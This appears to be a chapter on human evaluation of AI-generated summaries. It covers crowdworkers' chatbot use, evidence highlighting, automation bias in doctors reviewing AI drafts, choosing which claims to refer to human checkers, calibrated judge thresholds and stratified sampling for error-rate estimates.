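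There is little direct evidence on how expert and lay judgments of the same medical or legal summaries compare. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople rated every chatbot favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate. The groups were small and the texts weren't summaries, but the result is a good reason not to use a layperson's general impression as a measure of accuracy.

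Expert evaluation is even rarer in legal research. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) reports that only 20% of studies included human evaluation and only 9% of those used legal experts, which is less than 2% of all studies. Some legal tasks don't need experts. For *Gavel* (2026), four trained undergraduates used definitions to pick out 26 kinds of information from case summaries written for lay readers, a task that required no legal judgment.

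Trained lay annotators can sensibly check claims about names, dates, quantities and who did what, and refer any claim whose support depends on specialist knowledge to an expert. For example, they can usually tell whether a note gives the right dose by reading carefully, but a clinician should judge whether the symptoms in a conversation support a diagnosis.

### Annotators who ask a language model

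Crowdworkers can paste a source and a claim into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. Their labels then include the chatbot's mistakes, and an evaluator who uses them to test an LLM judge is comparing one model with another instead of with a human.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to write summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

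Much larger and more direct evidence now suggests that the practice is rare in online research generally. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people for studies, and matched them with 712,930 submissions. All the participants used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of participants accounted for 64% of those submissions.

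Faithfulness annotation may attract more AI assistance than the average study. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and checking a summary against a long source is often both. They had no histories from other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers used more than once a month. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for open-ended text doesn't cover. The risk of losing payment was little deterrent, since researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had clearly forbidden AI.

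Researchers often rely on guesswork to spot crowdworkers who use language models. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those, 44 had noticed language model use, most often through a typical writing style or suspiciously fast work. Neither sign is conclusive, and there is no writing style to check when annotators only give "supported" or "unsupported" labels.

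Stopping annotators from using chatbots doesn't guarantee good labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled political texts with copy and paste disabled and bot checks in place. They agreed less with the human coders than language models did. A verdict copied from a chatbot may therefore be more accurate than the worker's own, but it is useless as an independent check on a model.

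Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that needs only the labels. The evaluator has a language model label the same claims and sorts them by its answer. Within each group, the evaluator compares a worker with another worker:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

Suppose the model accepts 100 claims, and two careful annotators both reject the same 8. They agree on every claim, so their labels match 100% of the time. One annotator's label for one claim would match the other's label for a different claim about 85% of the time, because most labels are "supported". The score is the difference between these two rates, about 0.15. A worker who copies the model accepts all 100 claims and matches a careful annotator 92% of the time, whether the labels are for the same claim or different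 ones, so the score is 0.

An honest annotator who overlooks the same errors as the model will also score 0, so a low score justifies a closer look but not an accusation. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated cheaters on subjective labelling tasks, and it works best against people who copy the model or answer at random. It is less reliable against someone who reads the claim, consults the model and combines its answer with their own. To catch this, the evaluator needs test claims with known answers, including some that language models get wrong.

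## Highlighted evidence and machine-suggested errors

Finding the evidence is the slow part of judging a claim, so some researchers have given annotators software to speed it up. Highlighting tools mark the source passages that seem relevant to a claim and leave the verdict to the annotator. Other tools use a language model to write a critique that describes a supposed error in the claim. A critique can help more than a highlight, but it can also do more harm, because annotators see the model's verdict before forming their own.

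### What highlights changed

Krishna and colleagues tested highlights on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. To choose a program for finding the right passages, they first took 125 clauses from summaries written by people, marked the story sentences that best supported each clause, and compared eight programs' choices with their own. The best program, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three for 61% of clauses, compared with 47% for the runner-up and 31% for a word-overlap measure.

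For the main experiment, the researchers altered 50 clauses by changing a detail such as a name or by adding a negation. They also adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't give the error away. Annotators judged these clauses along with 50 unaltered ones. They saw either no highlights, up to five highlighted sentences chosen by SuperPAL, or highlighted sentences that the researchers had chosen by hand. Each annotator saw a given summary under only one of these conditions.

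| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Median time per clause | Median time per clause, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Chosen by SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlighting evidence hardly changed annotators' accuracy. Overall, the hand-chosen highlights saved one second per clause, and SuperPAL's seem to have added seven. At the start of a document, however, SuperPAL's saved 31 seconds per clause and the hand-chosen ones saved 55. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to learning, since after judging a few clauses, annotators knew the story well enough to find the evidence themselves.

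That early saving matters more when an evaluator sends people only the doubtful claims, because an annotator who judges two claims from each of 50 reports is always just starting on a document. But some of the time saved may come from skipping parts of the source, and an annotator who has skipped most of it can't reliably say that something isn't there.

The experiment also used only 100 clauses, so one percentage point is about one clause, and the researchers could easily have missed a real gain or loss of several points. A single accuracy figure can't show whether highlights made annotators more willing to accept clauses, because extra mistakes on the 50 altered clauses could cancel out extra correct answers on the 50 unaltered ones.

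### Claims with nothing to highlight

Each altered clause was originally correct, so the story usually still contained a passage that contradicted the altered version. Highlighting that passage can expose the error. For example, to expose the false claim that the Ben Nevis climb took nine hours, a tool only has to highlight "after six hours in heavy snow".

An invented claim has no passage in the source that settles it. For the sentence about the highest mountain in Britain, the tool would probably highlight the opening of the report, which mentions Ben Nevis but doesn't establish whether it is the highest, so the annotator would still have to read the rest.

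An annotator also cannot infer much from a tool's failure to find support, because tools often miss support that exists. SuperPAL's top five sentences included the right one for 68% of clauses. If it did equally well on 100 claims, 90 of them supported, it would miss the evidence for about 29 supported claims and find none for the 10 unsupported ones. Of the 39 claims without a useful highlight, only about a quarter would be errors.

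Krishna and colleagues also questioned five annotators who had used highlights on summaries written by models. Four found the highlights useful only sometimes. They helped most when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source almost word for word, and least with unsupported claims and heavy rewording. Pronouns, numbers and abbreviations also caused trouble. One annotator said that in poor summaries "the hints were often a mess". Four of the five also used keyword search, which worked well for names but less well for emotions or words with many synonyms.

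Highlights help annotators accept correct claims more quickly but do little to help them reject wrong ones more quickly. Annotators who are in a hurry or paid by the claim have a reason to accept whatever passage the tool offers. Krishna and colleagues warn that relying on highlights could bias judgments, and advise annotators to read the whole source first.

Ding and colleagues built highlighting into the annotation tool for VeriGray. When an annotator selects a summary sentence, the tool marks related passages in the article. It finds them using a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the model's processing of the others. Ding and colleagues added the highlights to save time, but they report no comparison of speed or accuracy with and without them.

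In the same tool, annotators also recorded the judgments behind each label, such as whether the sentence stated a fact and whether the article supported it. The tool rejected any label that didn't fit those judgments. This feature carries less risk of bias because it catches mistakes without suggesting a label.

### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. These results suggest that critiques could help people supervise models whose work is hard to check unaided.

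Evaluators need to know how often critiques persuade people of flaws that don't exist, as well as how many real flaws they help people find. The StorySumm workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions also rejected many faithful summaries. Filtering doesn't remove every false critique. About a fifth of the objections that Seo and colleagues reviewed were clearly wrong, even though a second model had judged them sound.

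A randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 measured more directly how far people follow a model that is wrong. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarizes the trial. Physicians whose language model gave error-prone recommendations were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. The investigators attributed the difference to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

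All these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and could consult standard medical resources, yet much of the bias remained. Ashoo takes the result to mean that training made no difference, but a comparison among trained physicians can't show that, since untrained ones might have done even worse.

An annotator comparing a claim with a text can often refute a bad suggestion by finding one sentence in the source, while a physician making a clinical decision may have to weigh many facts. Annotators may therefore defer less to suggestions when the claim concerns a date or a dose. They are likely to defer more when it concerns a motive or a cause, because no single sentence will refute the suggestion.

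### Doctors who approve drafts

Reviewers can also defer to the summary itself. Many hospitals now have a model draft documents and a doctor correct them, so the doctor has to check faithfulness on top of other work.

Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) describes a randomized trial of this arrangement in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 59 with templates and 58 with the model.

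Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They did much better with one type of error than with the other:

| Error in the model's draft | Number | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With 22 errors of each type, both rates are imprecise, but chance would not easily explain such a wide gap. The doctors presumably knew the children they were sending home, so an invented symptom would stand out. A wrong expansion is easier to miss because its initials match the notes. For instance, "PE" can stand for "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism". A highlighting tool might not help, since it would highlight the abbreviation, which fits both readings.

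The consequences appear to have been small. Assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records intended for physicians, and families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. The trial took place in a single department. Even so, doctors who had been asked to correct the drafts missed 20 of the 44 errors, although they edited most of the drafts. Yesil Science concludes that hospitals shouldn't use the amount of editing to measure safety, because it doesn't account for the errors doctors missed.

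A study at the hospital system NYU Langone suggests the same. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries, but senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had begun as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The trainees may have trusted polished text too much, or the model's drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. After the study, the hospital linked every fact in an AI-written summary to its source. This is a form of highlighting, and Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that it will be more useful for confirming correct facts than for exposing invented ones.

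Junior clinicians did even worse in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Ashoo reports that in simulated consultations they detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection rates were no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is evidence against the idea that people naturally check harder when an error could hurt someone. The participants were inexperienced, so the results may not apply to senior doctors.

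Editing a draft doesn't always save much time, either. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, 17 physicians each wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited a model's drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner than those who started from scratch, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Referral letters took longer with the drafts. Careful checking uses up some of the time the draft saves, and a large saving might mean that reviewers are checking too little.

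### Reviewers who rely on memory

A doctor who signs a discharge summary may check it against the patient's notes or against memory of the visit. There is evidence that reading the summary can change what the doctor remembers, which would make memory a poor standard.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Participants later read either an accurate or a misleading AI-written summary of it, then took a recognition test on what they had seen. Accuracy was 84% after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

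The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media gives more detail on the study's design in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026). The 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video. Telling them that AI had written it made no difference to the result, and neither did their familiarity with AI or their trust in it.

The experiment tested memory, so it didn't test annotators who have the source in front of them and can replay the video instead of remembering the collision. The result applies mainly to people who check a summary of something they saw or read earlier, such as a police officer approving a report or an employee approving the minutes of a meeting.

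Some annotators can consult the source but may also rely on memory. The readers whom Kim and colleagues recruited had finished their novels before seeing any summaries, and they also had searchable copies. One of Krishna and colleagues' annotators said that, with the better summaries, it was often enough to read a claim and "remember that it was correct". When an annotator works this way on a long source, a plausible error in the summary may already have altered their memory of it.

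The effect may vary in strength. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than those in the control and honest conditions, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who talked with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. This is a reason to be cautious about tools that let annotators discuss a claim with a model while they are still judging it.

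### Using the aids safely

Warnings offer weak protection. Trained physicians still followed bad advice, and people who knew that AI had written a summary misremembered the video as often as those who didn't. Changes to the procedure are more promising, though most of the evidence for them is indirect.

The most useful change is to have annotators record a verdict before they see the machine's. Suppose that, of 100 unsupported claims, an annotator working alone would catch 70 and an LLM judge would catch 60. If their misses were independent, the judge would flag 18 of the 30 errors that the annotator missed. The annotator could then catch up to 88 by rechecking the flagged claims. But an annotator who saw the judge's verdicts first and adopted them would catch only 60. Real gains will be smaller, because people and models often miss the same subtle errors.

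Ding and colleagues used this order for VeriGray, showing annotators the judges' objections only after the annotators had labelled the sentences. They didn't compare it with the reverse order, so its advantage in faithfulness annotation can only be inferred from studies of deference in other settings. However, it adds little work, and it gives the evaluator a label from before and after the critique for each disputed claim. A third reader who hasn't seen the critique can judge a sample of the changed labels, and if many of the changes are wrong, the critiques are doing harm.

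Annotators should also keep the source open and point to a passage whenever they change a verdict. If the source contradicts a claim, they can quote the contradicting words. If the source never mentions the claim, they should confirm that they have searched the whole text, because highlighting alone can't establish that a claim is missing.

An evaluator can measure deference directly by adding false critiques to the real ones and counting how many the annotators accept. The false critiques should be as specific and well argued as GPT-4's objection about the curse on Hope's father, because annotators will easily reject a careless one. The evaluator can also have people judge a random sample of the claims without aid. If they find errors that aided annotators miss, the aid has saved time but reduced accuracy.

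## Choosing which claims people should check

Highlights and critiques help people check each claim faster, but an evaluator can usually save more time by letting people skip most claims. This is safe only if the skipped claims contain few errors. Referral means sending a claim to a person because the evaluator doesn't trust the automatic verdict, so it needs a rule for deciding which verdicts to trust.

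Suppose a checker has scored 2,000 claims from a batch of summaries:

| Checker's verdict | Claims | Share unsupported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently supported | 1,400 | 2% | 28 |
| Uncertain | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Flagged as unsupported | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| All | 2,000 | 13.4% | 268 |

People who check every uncertain and flagged claim make 600 judgments. If they make no mistakes, they find 240 of the 268 errors (90%). A random sample of 600 claims would contain about 80 errors. Checking the other 1,400 claims as well would more than triple the work and find one error per 50 claims.

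With fewer than 600 judgments available, the choice between checking the uncertain claims and the flagged ones depends on what an editor will do with them. Checking the flagged claims finds the most errors per judgment. But an editor could delete all 200 without checking them, which would remove 140 errors and lose 60 correct statements. Deleting the 400 uncertain claims would lose 300 correct ones, so human judgment may be more useful there.

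In practice, nobody knows these shares in advance, so evaluators have to choose which claims to check using whatever signs of error they can observe. Each sign misses a different kind of error.

### Low confidence

If a checker scores claims from 0 to 1, its verdicts are least certain near the threshold, so an evaluator might send people every claim that scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With an LLM judge, the evaluator can prompt it for a confidence rating or look up the probability it assigned to its verdict.

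Both of these measures can be far too high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested them on preference evaluation, where a judge predicts which of two texts people will prefer. On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of annotators 76% of the time, but its confidence was off by almost 20 points on average, usually because it was too high. Such overconfidence puts wrong verdicts in the group that nobody reads.

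A good score identifies claims that the source only partly supports. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a passage saying that most chestnuts ripen within a 10-to-30-day period. A model's answer called this period the best time to harvest them, which the passage doesn't say, and the checker AlignScore gave the claim 0.61. A rule that sends low-confidence claims to a person would catch this one, but it would miss the claim that the Ben Nevis climbers set out on Sunday if the checker relied on shared wording and scored it 0.95.

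### Verdicts as a sign of confidence

In the study with the chestnut example, researchers used verdicts rather than scores to choose claims for human checking. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim true, false or unverifiable. People then labelled random samples of 100 and 76 claims to test the model's labels. Its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time.

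Random samples had shown that the labels "false" and "unverifiable" were unreliable, so six students rechecked only the claims with those labels. For answers by the small model Llama 3B, they rechecked 359 of 1,782 claims, which raised the accuracy of the labels from 78% to 91%. Rechecking these and 240 claims from another model took about 18 hours. The labels concerned factuality, but the same approach would work for faithfulness, because random samples show which labels are unreliable before researchers decide what to recheck. Without the samples, the researchers might have treated every flagged claim as an error.

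The students still skipped 1,423 claims under this procedure. If 10% of those were wrongly labelled true, about 140 claims are mislabelled, nearly as many as the roughly 160 that the dataset lists as false or unverifiable. This estimate is rough because it relies on a sample of 100 claims, and two annotators agreed on only 87% of them.

Ding and colleagues tested a similar idea for faithfulness on VeriGray. They reasoned that many summary sentences closely paraphrase the source, so a judge should handle those well and leave the harder ones to experts. They used the judge's own label as its confidence, with "explicitly supported" as the highest level, then "implicitly supported", then "dependent on outside knowledge". The evaluator chooses the lowest level to accept without human checking. Two figures describe the result:

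coverage = claims accepted without human checking / all claims

selective risk = unsupported claims among those accepted / claims accepted

In the 2,000-claim example, accepting only the confident verdicts gives a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 2%. Accepting the uncertain claims as well would raise coverage to 90% and selective risk to 7.1% (128 in 1,800).

The best judge in VeriGray, GPT-5 with retrieved web pages, kept selective risk (the error rate among accepted sentences) below 4% while covering over 60% of sentences. At those rates, it would accept about 1,230 of the 2,044 sentences, with fewer than 50 errors. People would read the other 800 or so, which would include at least 250 of the roughly 300 contradicting or fabricated sentences.

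An evaluator who has new summaries and lacks the annotators' saved web pages should expect somewhat worse results. GPT-5 was also one of the judges that prompted the annotators to recheck their labels, which may have brought the labels closer to its verdicts. Ding and colleagues found that judges mostly mistook sentences that depend on outside knowledge for supported ones, so a sentence like the one about Nicklaus and the Masters could pass without anyone reading it.

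### Disagreement among checkers

An evaluator who runs several automatic checkers can ask people to review the claims on which the checkers disagree. Bao and colleagues used this rule to build FaithBench, reasoning that reviewing errors that programs already catch wastes people's time. They ran five checkers, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, on ten models' summaries of each source. They kept a source only if the checkers disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries.

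This selection makes the checkers look worse than they are. When two checkers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so selecting summaries by disagreement guarantees poor scores for the checkers used to select them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's balanced accuracy was 45%, below chance. But the summaries do seem hard to check, because three small MiniCheck models that weren't used in the selection scored only 50 to 55%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of checkers and summarizers apply only to these difficult cases.

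Errors that every automatic checker accepts go undetected. Suppose two checkers each accept 20 of 100 unsupported claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about 4 of them, but if they share a weakness, they may accept the same 20. Different kinds of checkers are therefore more useful than several versions of one model, though even they can share a bias towards claims that copy the source's wording.

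The rule also leaves out claims that every checker flags. That suits a benchmark of hard cases, but a clinic correcting its notes needs to deal with those claims too, since they are the most likely to be errors.

### Disagreement with an existing human label

If a dataset already has human labels, an evaluator can look for bad ones by sending annotators the items where an automatic judge disagrees with the label. This method doesn't work for summaries that have no human labels.

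In the search by Seo and colleagues, at least one judge disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the items. Filtering out objections with weak reasoning halved that share. Having two people read each remaining item took about 46 hours, compared with 233 hours for the whole collection. But Ding and colleagues dropped the filter when they adapted the method for VeriGray, because it made the search miss more labelling errors.

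Nahum and colleagues found that language models disagreed with the original labels on up to about 40% of examples, depending on the dataset. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, the models disagreed with 17.5% of the labels. Experts found that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, a little under half of those disputed.

When a judge makes the same mistake as the original annotators, no dispute arises and the error remains. The people who settle disputes may also side with the judge too readily. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' reasons and quoted spans may have influenced their reviewers, particularly on datasets with coarse labels. The audit in *Averaging Bias* reread only summaries labeled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five judges had flagged. This stricter rule reduces false alarms but leaves more wrong labels uncorrected.

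### Hard claim types and serious errors

Confidence and disagreement flag a claim only when a checker shows some sign of trouble. An evaluator can also refer claims to people based on what they are about, whatever the checker's verdict. Claims about causes and the order of events are obvious candidates, since recent judges often get them wrong. Which claims to refer also depends on the checker. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck 7B did much worse than OpenAI's o1 on claims requiring several steps of reasoning, so someone using a small checker might refer those as well.

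This rule can find errors among the confident verdicts. Suppose 100 of the 1,400 confidently supported claims state a cause or a sequence, and those 100 contain 10 of the 28 hidden errors. Checking them finds one error per 10 judgments, five times the rate across all 1,400. Most of the claims people read will still be correct, and the rule misses errors of any type not on the list. The list also goes out of date when the evaluator changes the checker or the summarizer.

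An evaluator may also want people to check the claims where a mistake would do the most harm. In a hospital summary, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong appointment date. If a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful, a dose that the automatic checker gives a 2% chance of error has an expected harm of 2 (0.02 × 100), while a date with a 25% chance has an expected harm of 0.25. A person should check the dose first, even though the date is more likely to be wrong.

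There is little evidence on how well choosing claims by potential harm works. Existing severity scales measure something other than harm. Bao and colleagues rank labels from consistent through benign and questionable to unwanted. Ding and colleagues' VeriGray scale treats a contradiction as more severe than a fabrication, so it would rank a contradicted middle initial as worse than an invented allergy. To choose claims by harm, the evaluator has to write a new list of claims to check with someone who knows how readers will use the summaries. Any such list will leave out some dangerous claims, such as "The patient takes no other medicines," because they look routine.

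### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A confidence rule needs a cut-off, and the choice is often a guess. Jung and colleagues developed a way to set it so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a stated rate. The evaluator chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a chance, δ, that the method will fail to keep to it. The method aims for:

P(judge agrees with people, given that it returns a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

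This holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If α and δ are both 0.1, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least 90% of the time, and the procedure will deliver on that at least nine times in ten. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the judge's confidence. The judge receives the same pair of texts five times, each time with five example judgments from a different annotator. The evaluator averages the probabilities that it gives to each answer, takes the answer with the higher average as the verdict, and uses that average as the confidence.
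2. Collect human labels for a calibration set of about 500 pairs. For each possible threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it would accept, and calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and loosen it gradually. Stop when the upper limit exceeds α, and keep the last threshold that passed.
4. Pass the remaining pairs to a stronger and more expensive judge, which has its own threshold, set on the calibration pairs that the weaker judge left undecided. If the last judge is also unsure, return no verdict.

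The upper limit provides a safety margin. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration pairs and the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. With δ at 0.1, the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes a 10% target. With 17 disagreements, the observed rate of 8.5% is still below 10%, but the upper limit is about 11.6%, so the threshold fails.

On the Reddit summaries, the confidence estimate in step 1 reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average miscalibration from almost 20 points to 4. Much of this improvement may come from averaging several prompts, since miscalibration was only 8 points when Jung and colleagues gave the example judgments random labels.

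The full method used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo. It reached verdicts on 55.7% of pairs and met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. Choosing GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, with no safety margin, gave verdicts on 57.7% of pairs, only 2 percentage points more, but met the target in just 47.5% of the divisions.

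Jung and colleagues' model judges left some pairs undecided, and an evaluator could send those to people. One person's label may not be enough, because people often disagree on the cases that are hard for models. In a test on chatbot answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the rest.

### What the guarantee assumes

A target that works for preferences can be useless for faithfulness, because unsupported claims are so rare that a judge could meet it by approving everything. An evaluator should therefore apply the guarantee only to "supported" verdicts and set the tolerated error rate well below the share of claims that are unsupported. In the 2,000-claim example, that share is 13.4%, so a tolerated rate of 2 or 3% would be reasonable.

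The guarantee also applies only to agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set, so a judge that misses the same errors they did will seem accurate. And it covers the average over all accepted verdicts, so the risk could be 2% overall but 20% among claims about causes.

The calibration items must come from the same population as the new items. Jung and colleagues tested a mismatch by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, but with an 85% agreement target, coverage fell from about 63% to 55%. This was a mild change, since the questions still came from users of the same website. A threshold calibrated on news summaries would be a poor choice for summaries of court judgments.

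When the data change more than this, the guarantee no longer holds, and the checker's output may not show this. Suppose a developer replaces the summarizer, and the new model's errors are subtler. The checker might still mark 1,400 claims as confidently supported. If 6% of them are now wrong, they include 84 errors instead of 28, and only new human labels would reveal the increase.

Later work has extended these methods. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted preference judgments. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a model to judge whether answers to factual questions are correct. If a judgment is too uncertain, the model searches the web and tries again. If the new judgment is still too uncertain, the model leaves the answer for human review, which the researchers did not carry out. On one set of questions, with a tolerated error rate of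 20%, searching raised the coverage of the small model Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82%.

Strict targets were much harder to meet. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the same judge covered 74% of answers at a tolerated error rate of 20%, but only 4% at 10% and none at 5%. Stronger judges would presumably do better, but an evaluator who needs a very low error rate on difficult material may have to send nearly everything to people.

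Badshah and colleagues also repeated their web searches three months later. On average, fewer than half of the pages were the same, yet the error rate stayed within every target they tested. This is reassuring about changes in evidence, though the questions and answers were the same. Their guarantee strictly applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but they searched many pairs for the one with the best coverage. They also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search.

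### Choosing texts to test a judge

Before trusting a judge's verdicts, an evaluator may want to know how closely its scores follow human ones. This requires a small, representative set of texts rather than a collection of doubtful cases. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use other models to choose this set.

Several models, including the judge being evaluated, first score all the texts, which costs little money. The evaluator calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across the full collection, then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the annotators can manage. The annotators label the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement across the full collection. If models tend to disagree on the same texts as people, that subset should also give a good estimate of the judge's agreement with people.

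Unell and colleagues tested this method on 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts, with 5 to 50 texts for people to label. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, 25 labels gave as accurate an estimate as 50. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour for a specialist, this would save about $1,040.

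An evaluator who tests a judge only once has less to gain than these averages suggest. In single trials, the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time. With 50 texts, it did worse than random selection more often than it did better on two of the four measures of agreement. The method is therefore most useful to someone who tests many judges and can collect only a few labels each time. The human ratings were scores on short scales, such as 1 to 5, so the savings might differ for "supported" and "unsupported" labels.

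### Checking the confident verdicts

None of the referral rules would find all 28 errors among the 1,400 confident verdicts in the example. A random sample would miss most of them too, but evaluators can use it to check whether the total is really about 28. In a sample of 150 of these claims, an evaluator would expect about 3 errors if the true rate were 2%, and about 15 if it were 10%. Finding 15 would mean that the 1,400 verdicts contained roughly 140 errors and that the threshold was far too lenient.

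The evaluator should mix the sampled claims in with the referred ones and hide the checker's verdicts, because annotators who know that a claim is probably correct may read it less carefully. The evaluator should also record which claims came from the random sample, since an average over the referred claims would greatly overstate the error rate. Any errors in the sample can be used to improve the selection rule. If they all concern the order of events, for example, the evaluator can start referring every claim of that type. A new sample is needed whenever the summarizer, checker or type of source changes.

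## Estimating the error rate from a partly checked sample

Referral rules select the claims most likely to be wrong for human review, so the error rate among the labeled claims is a poor estimate of the system's overall error rate. Suppose an evaluator has a budget for 200 human labels for the earlier batch of 2,000 claims. The batch contains 1,400 confident, 400 uncertain and 200 flagged claims, with error rates of 2%, 25% and 70%. The overall error rate is 13.4%, but the evaluator doesn't know any of these rates.

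A tempting plan is to spend all 200 labels on uncertain claims and trust the checker about the rest. On average, people would find 25% of the uncertain claims unsupported, which implies 100 errors among the 400. The checker's verdicts add no errors from the confident claims and 200 from the flagged ones:

estimate = (0 + 100 + 200) / 2,000 = 15.0%

The plan's estimate of 15.0% is close to the true rate of 13.4% only because two mistakes partly cancel. It misses 28 errors among the confident claims and counts 60 correct claims among the flagged ones as errors. If 6% of the confident claims and 90% of the flagged ones were unsupported, the true rate would be 18.2%, but the plan would still give 15.0%. The estimate's standard error, which measures how much it varies from one sample to the next, is only 0.6 points, so the evaluator would report a precise but wrong figure. Labelling more of the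 uncertain claims wouldn't help, because the mistakes are in the confident and flagged claims, which nobody reads.

A random sample of 200 from the whole batch has no such bias. With a true rate p and n labels:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.134 × 0.866 / 200) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

About 95% of such samples would give an estimate within 4.7 points of the truth, so between roughly 9% and 18%.

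### Sampling each group separately

Random samples differ partly because some happen to contain more flagged claims than others. An evaluator can prevent this by treating the three groups as strata and drawing a fixed number of claims at random from each. If W is a stratum's share of the batch, p its true error rate, p̂ the rate that people find in its sample and n its number of labels, then:

estimate = sum of W × p̂ over the strata

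standard error = √(sum of W² × p(1 − p) / n over the strata)

The simplest division is proportional to size, which gives the strata 140, 40 and 20 labels. The standard error is then

√(0.7² × 0.0196/140 + 0.2² × 0.1875/40 + 0.1² × 0.21/20) = √0.000361 = 0.019, or 1.9 points

This division uses 140 labels on claims that are nearly all correct. Neyman allocation instead assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its share of the batch times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the stratum's claims are errors.

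| Stratum | Share of batch | Error rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Proportional labels | Neyman labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently supported | 0.7 | 2% | 0.140 | 0.098 | 140 | 85 |
| Uncertain | 0.2 | 25% | 0.433 | 0.087 | 40 | 75 |
| Flagged | 0.1 | 70% | 0.458 | 0.046 | 20 | 40 |

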